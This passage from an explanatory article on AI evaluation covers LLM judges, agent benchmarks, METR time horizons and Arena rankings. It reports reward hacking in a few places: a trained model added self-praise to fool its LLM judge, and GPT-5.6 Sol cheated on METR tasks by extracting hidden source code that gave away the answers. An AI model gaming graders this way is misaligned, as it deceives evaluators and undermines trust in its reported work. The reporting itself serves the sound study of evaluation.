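That result is good but less impressive than it looks, because the raters passed only about 23% of the answers, and a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The method also limits which conversations the test can include, since the researchers had to leave out those where even the narrow question was too hard for an LLM.

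The evidence is weaker for longer rubrics, where He and colleagues compared LLM judges with experts using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses. The o3-mini judge scored 0.72, and Llama 4 Maverick, without special training, scored 0.52. These figures can't be compared directly with the 94% because F1 is not a percentage of agreement. They still show that the choice of judge matters and that the judge behind the AdvancedIF scores often differed from the experts.

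Such errors matter more under all-pass scoring. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, it will fail about one in five perfect answers when there are 21 criteria. It can also pass an answer that should fail by wrongly accepting the only criterion the answer missed.

The judge in *GDP.pdf* never sees the PDF. It receives one criterion at a time, and each criterion already contains the fact to look for. This makes grading easy, but the judge can miss a false statement that no criterion covers. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a companion test on spreadsheets, uses a judge that can open the file. Some of its criteria also require a list to be complete and to contain nothing extra.

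Models can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, just as the over-trained Qwen model exploited a program. When He and colleagues trained a model on an LLM judge's verdicts, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which sometimes misled the judge. The researchers solved this by adding a criterion that penalised such self-praise. The problem matters even when no one trains a model on a particular benchmark, since a habit that raises scores from one LLM judge may well raise scores from others.

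### Favouritism and panels of judges

LLM judges may favour their own model family, but the MultiChallenge results show no sign of this. The judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the six models tested. It gave itself 12.9%, close to the human raters' 12.5%, and both ranked it last. It scored OpenAI's o1-preview slightly lower than the raters did. This may not hold when a judge has to assess tone, which is more subjective than a question about nuts.

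Surge AI's run of GDP.pdf has a more obvious risk, because its judge is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and four of the top six models in late November were from Google. Garre and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but reply that checking one criterion is much more constrained than writing an answer. The July scores support them, since OpenAI and Anthropic took the top eight places with the same judge, and Gemini 3.5 Flash itself scored 14%. Having a judge from another company mark the same answers would test this directly. Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge in its run, but that doesn't settle the matter because the models receive the documents in a different form.

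Artificial Analysis doesn't tell this judge which model wrote an answer. That prevents favouritism based on the name, but a judge may still respond to a familiar style. Some of its other tests use a panel of three judges. In AA-Briefcase each judge marks different criteria, but two other tests combine all three verdicts:

- In MLCR-AA, a set of 60 open questions, the majority decides.
- In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a task's score is the share of judges who passed every criterion, unless the work contains a serious fabrication, which brings the score to zero.

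Dividing the work among judges reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism but doesn't correct individual mistakes, which a majority vote can do. If each of three judges were wrong about 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. Judges trained on similar data probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. Voting also requires three times as many judgements.

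Changing the judge doesn't always change scores much. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the LLM judges for three benchmarks in its index and updated a fourth benchmark. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, and the largest change was a rise of 2.7 points. However, the judges for those three benchmarks mainly compare an answer with a known correct one, which takes less judgement than marking a memo.

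### Do the same models lead?

The leaders on IFBench, which a program checks, do not lead on the tests that need a judge. Grok 4.3 had the top IFBench score in late November, but it came 14th of 17 models on GDP.pdf in July. Grok 4.20 tied for second on IFBench, but a beta version came tenth of 18 on ComplexConstraints in June. The comparison is rough because the effort settings differ and GDP.pdf also requires a model to read charts and floor plans, but the gaps are too wide for a point or two of noise to explain.

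The kind of marking doesn't explain the difference. A program also marks HANDBOOK.md, and its leaders overlap with those of the tests that use an LLM judge. In November 2026, Surge AI listed scores on all three of its tests for these five models:

| Model | ComplexConstraints | GDP.pdf | HANDBOOK.md Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 70.9% | 56.4% | 49.8% |
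| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.3% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 51.2% | 47.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 64.8% | 53.0% | 33.9% |

These models score almost the same on each of the first two tests, but their scores on HANDBOOK.md span 18 points. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 swap places on HANDBOOK.md. Two other Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, tie for first with Gemini 4 Neon there, though neither Claude model is in the top six on the other two tests. Meeting a long list of demands in one answer is apparently a different skill from following a rulebook over dozens of actions.

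Training results suggest that some of these skills are related. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 prompts written like those in ComplexConstraints. The model's AdvancedIF score rose by 8.4 points, whereas training on IFTrain's program-checked constraints had slightly lowered a different Qwen model's score. Qwen3-4B's MultiChallenge score rose by 10.1 points, even though every training prompt was a single request. On the conversations that test whether a model keeps following a rule given at the start, its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%.

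Surge AI sells training data of this kind, so it has a financial interest in the result. The gain on AdvancedIF may also come partly from a style shared by the training data and the benchmark, since Surge AI supplied the experts for both. MultiChallenge is better evidence because it comes from Scale AI, a competitor of Surge AI.

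## How is multi-step problem solving tested?

Some tests of multi-step problem solving grade only the model's final answer. In others, the model works as an agent, using tools over many turns, and is graded on what it has produced or changed by the end. Splitting the cost of a holiday could be either kind of task. One test might include all the receipts in the question and grade the model's answer about who owes whom. Another might give the model an inbox of receipts and a blank spreadsheet, so that it also has to find the receipts and notice that the one for the boat trip is missing.

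### Problems with one checkable answer

HLE-Diamond is a corrected and shortened version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions from Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis runs it without giving models access to tools. The model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, and an LLM judge compares the answer with the key. Each half has its own score, and the reasoning half is the better guide to multi-step work.

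The overall score also depends on whether a model accepts images. The test has 272 questions with an image, and a text-only model receives only the text of these questions. Artificial Analysis still counts them, so a text-only model that failed them all could score at most 72.8%.

CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems. The answer may be a number, a formula or a short piece of Python code, and an official server marks it. Code is harder to guess than a number because it has to give the right result for different inputs. When CritPt v2 came out, seven frontier models solved 30 of the problems in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis uses only the other 40 in its index. A model that solves those 30 and 20 of the others would score 71% on the full test but 50% on the 40-problem subset.

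LiveBench's reasoning questions have included logic puzzles in which the model uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Each puzzle has one solution, so a program can mark the answers. The organisers regularly replace questions to limit contamination, which happens when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data.

Answer keys are sometimes wrong. Suppose a model's answers match the key on 47 of 50 physics calculations. Experts recheck the other three and find that two of the human solutions contain errors and the model's answers are correct, so its score rises from 94% to 98%. On a test of this size, each error in the key moves a score by two percentage points. Corrections probably raise scores more often than they lower them, since people have little reason to recheck answers that agree with the key. After this correction, a later model could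 gain only one more question, so the test can hardly show whether it is better.

A correct answer doesn't prove that every step was right, because two mistakes can cancel out. These tests also leave out much of what makes long tasks difficult, such as finding the right information and dealing with tool failures.

### An agent task from prompt to grade

AA-Briefcase is one of the longest agent tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Its tasks belong to simulated business projects that last several weeks. Suppose one of them asks which of three cities a chain of bakeries should expand to, and wants a cost spreadsheet and a short memo. It would go like this:

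1. The harness starts a sealed computer and fills two read-only folders, one with files for the whole project and one with files for that week. They hold the sort of material that piles up in an office, such as emails, Slack messages, interview transcripts and market research.
2. The model receives a description of the project and the task, with the exact names of the two files it has to produce. The prompt also explains that it has 500 steps and can't ask the user anything.
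3. The model replies with a command, perhaps to list the folders. The harness runs the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command.
4. After many such turns, the model finds an email with a new rent for one of the cities. It corrects the spreadsheet, and a different city now comes out cheapest.
5. The model saves both files and calls the "finish" tool with a summary and the location of each file. Artificial Analysis doesn't grade anything that the model leaves out of this call.
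6. An LLM judge reads the files and marks one criterion at a time, such as "the memo recommends the city that is cheapest after the change in rent".
7. LLM judges also compare the files with another model's work on the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation.
8. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo score. For the rubric part, a program compares how two models did on the criteria and treats the result as a match between them.

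A model that missed the email might still write a clear, well-organised memo. It would fail the criterion on the recommendation but could win the comparison because of its presentation.

The test has 91 tasks in four scenarios, and each model attempts every task once. Each scenario covers several weeks, but each task is a separate run. Later tasks may come with standard versions of the earlier work, which are the same for every model, so a mistake in week one doesn't affect the tasks in week three. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes one of the main difficulties of a real project, which is dealing with the effects of earlier mistakes.

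### Terminal, office and customer-service work

The other agent tests in the index use programs for some or all of the marking. The table shows the leaders in early autumn 2026, before the release of Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Test | Tasks | Limit per task | Grader | Leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66, three attempts each | 500 steps and 8 hours | Test programs, all of which must pass | GPT-6 Astra 59.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 52.0%, Claude Opus 5 49.0% |
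| AutomationBench-AA | 657, one attempt each | 50 turns | Program that checks the final state of the apps | GPT-6 Astra 68.5%, Grok 4.6 66.7%, GLM-5.3 62.2% |
| AA-Briefcase | 91, one attempt each | 500 turns | LLM judges | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, then GPT-6 Astra |

The AA-Briefcase order comes from the index update that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September. GPT-6 Astra was about 85 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means GPT-6 Astra would win about 62% of comparisons between the two. The other scores come from Artificial Analysis's announcement of the next update.

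Terminal-Bench tasks range from software and security to science and media, and an agent may have to produce a database, a mathematical proof, a design for a machine part or a musical score. Before accepting a task, the Terminal-Bench team has experts review it and runs several agents on it, including one that tries to cheat. Marking takes place on a separate system, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests.

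Agents may use the internet in Terminal-Bench but are told not to look for solutions to the task. The Terminal-Bench team found this instruction "surprisingly effective". Version 4.0 still drops two earlier tasks because their solutions had become public. According to the team, it also drops two tasks that every recent model solved in all five attempts, two that models refused to do and two with other problems, and it corrects 19 others.

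In AutomationBench-AA, the agent has to find out for itself which functions each app offers and call them in the right order. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in 41.6% of tasks. The remaining 26.9 points of its score were partial credit from the other tasks, on which it averaged 46%, including zeros for broken guardrails.

The ranking also seems to change without partial credit. Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 are close behind GPT-6 Astra on the main score, but for fully completed tasks, Artificial Analysis instead compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 (32.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (28.3%).

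The tau-bench family tests agents that must also deal with a customer. The first version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, who may want to exchange a pair of shoes, for instance. The agent has a set of company rules, along with tools for looking up and changing orders. At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the state it should be in, so an agent that promises an exchange but never enters it will fail.

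A later version, τ²-Bench, added technical support tasks for a phone company, in which the simulated customer can also use tools, for example to restart the phone. Artificial Analysis used τ²-Bench until June 2026, then replaced it with the banking tasks of τ³-Bench. A few months later, it replaced those with AutomationBench-AA.

### Success on every attempt

A shop needs an agent that handles exchanges correctly every time, not just on average. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the share of tasks that a model solves in all of k separate attempts. GPT-4o, one of the best models in mid-2024, solved fewer than half of the tau-bench tasks on a single attempt. It solved fewer than 25% of the online shop tasks in all of eight attempts.

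Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose Model A always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, while Model B has a 60% chance on each task every time:

| | pass@1 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 8% |

Model A is easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks to give it. Real models are somewhere in between. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

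Evaluators often run more attempts than k, which gives a steadier estimate. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, then

pass^k for that task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of the c successes. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The score for the whole test is the average over all tasks.

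Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 to score AA-AnalystAgent, a test of 80 data-analysis tasks. A model gets credit for a task only if all five attempts are right. Pass^5 is easy to confuse with pass@5, which usually requires only one correct attempt in five. Model B would score 99% on pass@5.

### What happens to small errors over 100 steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, every step matters, and it can't repair any mistake, its chance of getting through 100 steps is

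0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

This calculation often appears in arguments that agents can't be trusted with long tasks. Its weak point is the assumption that mistakes are never repaired. Software that crashes usually prints an error message, which an agent can read before trying again. If the agent notices and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%.

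Many tasks are done by making and correcting errors. METR's typical example of a several-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

The simple calculation can also be too optimistic about agents. An agent that misreads the request at step three may carry out the next 97 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong result. Some actions are hard to undo, such as emailing a customer's details to the wrong person. AutomationBench-AA reflects this by scoring a task zero if the agent breaks a guardrail, however well it does the rest.

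The number of steps also depends on the model. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions than Claude Fable 5 but used fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Their pass rates were almost equal, at 34.4% and 33.8%. Because a step count partly reflects how a model works, it is a poor measure of task length.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, an approach Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, it was about 110 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long o3 worked on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

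According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures human times by paying professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For tasks without a reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

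The model attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. For a model with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the curve gives:

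| Human time | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the 80% and 50% horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper. For Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

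The curve alone isn't enough for people who need higher reliability. In the example above, the formula gives a 99% horizon of just over a minute. But METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with a larger set of tasks and got almost the same figure, 196 days.

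### How reliable are the horizons?

By 2026, METR's task set had few tasks hard enough to test the best models. It has about 230 tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June show how uncertain the numbers had become. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

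| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what a user would get, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating. METR's agreement with OpenAI also required the company's approval before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

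Even without cheating, results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In March, METR (2026) put the usual uncertainty from this choice at a factor of two in either direction. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. METR suspects that most of this drop came from a handful of optimisation tasks, which suit this model. Contamination could also explain such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

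The shape of the curve can produce odd results. METR took the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to a factor of two.

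The human times are also rough. METR estimates that four out of five individual times are within a factor of three of the true value. ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the effect of such errors in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because errors in the human times tend to shift all the models' horizons together. For the same reason, these errors should affect model rankings less than the horizons themselves.

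The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

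A more basic objection is that METR's main tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and security, and have clear goals that a program can check. The people who set the human times were also new to each task. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work for an employee who knows the project and its history.

METR addressed some of this in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added evidence on capabilities that could speed up AI research. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.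 Models are still improving rapidly on tasks with checkable results, but a long time horizon in software evidently doesn't imply good judgement.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

Some evaluators set one very difficult problem and record only whether a model solves it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no intentionally planted way in. The network took five months to build, and the institute expected it to remain unsolved for some time.

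In *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes.

The models worked without human help, but the conditions favoured them. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company's security team might well have noticed and stopped them.

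The result is strong evidence of a jump in ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. It doesn't show which of the two Astra models is better at this work. A test that measures only one outcome can go from impossible to saturated in one generation of models.

### What changes with the harness

Every agent's score measures the model and its harness together. The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, can change how often the model succeeds, how much it costs to run and how it fails.

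METR compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for use with their models. One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Another, Triframe, adds an adviser that suggests a strategy before each action. In February, METR (2026) found no sign that the developers' tools gave Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than its own harnesses did.

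*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports modest differences as well. With the same model, pass rates in different harnesses were at most eight points apart, and most of the gaps were small enough to be chance. Token use varied far more, with one harness using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Each harness also had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models in the study. In OpenCode, for example, agents tended to get stuck in idle loops or run out of time.

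Harnesses that suit a particular benchmark may have a larger effect. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared specialist harnesses with a general one that requires the model to write Python code for every action, even web searches. They found tentative evidence that the specialist ones do better.

Eight points is more than GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is 7.1 points. Artificial Analysis ran both models in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, so a difference in tools can't explain that lead, though this harness may suit GPT-6 Astra better.

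Time and output limits can also affect results. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, and most frontier models now rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes still does. In its official leaderboard run, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and also hit its output limit. The Terminal-Bench team notes that a higher limit was available and might have helped.

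A harness also has to manage the growing record of the agent's work. In its Terminal-Bench runs, Artificial Analysis gives the model the full record. In GDPval-AA, its test of work from 44 occupations, the harness has the model summarize the record once it fills 70% of the text the model can take in, then deletes the earlier turns. This lets the model continue working, but it loses any detail it left out of the summary unless it finds that detail again in the files.

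Such differences make it risky to compare scores from separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 in Codex and 39.9% on version 4.0 in mini-swe-agent. The tasks, time limits, harness and testing organisation all differed between the two runs, so the 5.5-point rise is not evidence that the model improved.

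## How does a crowdsourced arena turn votes into a ranking?

Visitors to Arena bring their own tasks and judge the answers, whereas evaluators choose the tasks in the tests described so far. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, calls each comparison a battle.

### From a prompt to a counted vote

Suppose a visitor wants an email asking a landlord to fix the boiler, in at most 80 words.

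1. The visitor types the request in Battle mode. Arena picks two models at random and shows their answers side by side without names.
2. Answer A has 74 words and is rather curt. Answer B has 96 words and is friendlier. The visitor could call it a tie, but votes for B.
3. Arena reveals the names. Votes cast after this point don't count. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the next battle has two newly drawn models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.
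4. Arena discards votes that it considers unreliable.
5. The remaining votes go into a statistical fit that gives each model a score, and the leaderboard lists the models in order of score.

The vote counts in full for B, although B broke the word limit. Perhaps the visitor didn't notice, or didn't mind.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several of the filters in step 4. Arena drops battles in which an answer reveals which model wrote it, votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and image requests that reached a text model by mistake. It also removes the rare battles in which a model faced itself.

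Some votes now come from ordinary chats. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its direct-chat sessions into battles between two random models, and since May it has counted these votes. The prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and instruction following. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena estimates the size of both biases and corrects for them when it calculates the ranking.

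### Who votes, and what they ask

Anyone can vote. The FAQ describes the voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give numbers for each group. Voters choose to visit a site for comparing AI models, so they are probably more interested in AI than most people who use a chatbot at work.

According to Zhang, about three quarters of each day's prompts in December 2024 were new. In November 2025, Arena classed about a third of all prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert-level, so the overall text ranking rests mainly on prompts that Arena doesn't class as hard. Arena also sorted prompts into eight occupational fields, including software, writing, business, law and medicine.

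### The Bradley-Terry formula

Arena's scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength score for each contestant. If A and B are the scores of two models, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

The predicted chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. With equal scores, each model has a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-scoring model odds of ten to one, or 91%. Adding 100 points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1,527 means nothing by itself. For the same reason, scores from separate fits may not be comparable. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the company's open-source ranking code, includes a small example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124.

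On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard from Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527. The formula gives it these chances against some of the others:

| Opponent | Score | Gap | Predicted win rate for Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 20 | 53% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
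| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

The top model should beat the second in only slightly more than half of votes. Even Granite 4.1 8B, small enough to run on a good laptop, should win about one vote in five. Arena also publishes a confidence interval for each score and uses these intervals to show the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold.

### How the scores are fitted

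For any set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each vote. A computer searches for the scores that make the full set of actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

Suppose voters have compared each pair of three models, A, B and C, 100 times. A beat B 60 times, B beat C 60 times, and A beat C 60 times.

| Pair | Actual wins | Fitted gap | Predicted wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
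| A against B | 60 | 47 points | 57 |
| B against C | 60 | 47 points | 57 |
| A against C | 60 | 94 points | 63 |

No set of scores can match all three results. A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. Under the formula these odds multiply, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. The fitted scores are a compromise, but they still reproduce each model's total wins. For example, the predicted wins for A add up to 57 + 63 = 120, its actual total.

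Elo ratings change after every match, so the order of the matches affects the result. A Bradley-Terry fit can instead use all the match results at once, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes. LMArena adopted this method in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The Michigan researchers found that Bradley-Terry could overrate a newer model when some models have had many more matches than others. By December 2025, LMArena had added a reweighting step for models with fewer matches.

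A common scale allows comparisons between models that were never paired in a vote. The 427 models on the leaderboard form 90,951 possible pairs, and a model that left the site in 2023 can't have been paired with one released in 2026. The formula connects such models through a chain of opponents, multiplying the odds at each link as in the example.

Arena also publishes some scores that don't come directly from people. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEvals, which ranks AI models using reward models. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), these are trained to predict people's preferences based on millions of Arena users' choices. Arena presents the results as immediate ratings to use while human votes accumulate.

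### How ties count

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, according to Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They found that 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties in data from 2023 and 2024. At that rate, the top model's 55% against the fifteenth-place model in the leaderboard example could mean 75 wins, 70 ties and 55 losses in 200 votes, so it would win outright only 37.5% of the time.

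A tie also pulls two scores together. If the formula gives the weaker model a 22% chance of winning and the voter calls a tie, that model has done better than expected, so its score rises. Battles from direct chats have no ties, because Arena discards the vote if the user skips the choice.

### Style control

Voters may like an answer because it is long and neatly laid out, even if its content is no better. Style control is a statistical adjustment meant to remove the effect of length and formatting from the scores. Arena adds measures of both to the regression (the fit that estimates the scores), which then has roughly this form:

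log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + a × (difference in length) + b × (difference in formatting)

The fit estimates a and b along with the strengths. It can separate style from strength because the difference in length between the same two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. If the longer answer tends to win whichever model wrote it, a will be positive.

Suppose Model A usually writes longer answers than Model B and wins 60% of their battles, which corresponds to a 70-point lead. If the fit shows that a length difference of this size is generally worth 50 points, A's lead shrinks to 20 points, which predicts a win rate of about 53% when the answers are equally long.

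The adjustment covers only the features that Arena measures. A flattering tone or a confident but false statement can still win votes and raise a model's score. In July 2026, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference.

Style control can also remove real differences in quality. If voters prefer a longer answer because it explains something the shorter one leaves out, the regression may attribute some of that real advantage to length. The right correction also depends on the kind of question. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the plain Bradley-Terry formula the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

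### Categories of prompts

A category is a group of similar prompts with its own ranking. Arena picks prompts for its expert category by how specific they are and how much reasoning they need. Changing how prompts are sorted into categories can also change past results. In October 2025, LMArena tightened its rule for coding prompts, which had let in text that only looked like code, and applied the new rule to old votes too.

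On 22 November 2026, the menu on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) offered chat leaderboards for text, search, vision and documents, and others for web development, images, video and agents. It had no separate entries for instruction following, hard prompts or maths. The changelog to late October doesn't announce that Arena has dropped them, though, and several appear in it:

| Category | Latest clear sign of it in the changelog |
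| --- | --- |
| Instruction following | May 2026, when Arena described the prompts from direct chats |
| Hard prompts | November 2025, when they made up about a third of prompts |
| Maths | November 2025, as one of the eight occupational fields |
| Expert | April 2026, when Arena added GPT-5.5 to this leaderboard |
| Coding | October 2025, when LMArena changed the sorting rule |

So these categories may still exist as filters, but they are no longer among the site's main leaderboards.

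Even a ranking based only on instruction-following prompts would differ from a test such as IFBench, because voters still decide which answer wins. The email about the boiler belongs in this category because of its word limit, but the answer that broke the limit won.

### What happens when similar models compete

Giving each model a single score assumes that model A's predicted win rate against model B, and B's against model C, determine A's predicted win rate against C, even if voters have never compared A with C. This is a strong assumption, and it can fail when models' strengths vary with the prompt or the voter.

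Bakshi and colleagues tested the rule on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, covering 129 models. For pairs with at least three opponents in common, they compared the direct result with the one implied by the battles against those opponents. The rule worked well for unrelated models. Plotting the direct log-odds against the implied ones gave a slope of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match.

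Between related models the results were more lopsided than the scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that weren't ties. Their results against other models implied only 60.3%. The researchers describe the difference with a multiplier, k, on the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(k(B − A)/400))

With k = 1 this is the ordinary formula. They estimated k for different kinds of pairs, leaving out ties:

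| Kind of pair | k | A predicted 70% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated models | 1 | 70% |
| Same company, different generations | 1.12 | 72% |
| Same generation, different sizes | 1.26 | 74% |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 76% |

Choice theorists have known of this effect since the 1960s. People choosing between two recordings of the same symphony compare the few details that differ, so they usually pick the better one. The choice between a symphony and a jazz album depends more on taste, so it is harder to predict.

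To put this mathematically, suppose an answer's appeal is the model's score plus random variation. If two models tend to do unusually well or badly on the same prompts, their random variations are correlated, and part of the variation cancels out when a voter compares them. If that correlation is ρ, and unrelated models have none, k is about 1/√(1 − ρ). A k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. The researchers also found that votes were more decisive when two models' answers were worded more alike, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

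Arena counts a tie as half a win, which reduces the effect. Versions of one model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models, so voters tended either to call closely related models equal or to clearly prefer one. Counting ties as half wins lowered the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also suggested lopsided results between related models, but less strongly. Neither set includes the current frontier models.

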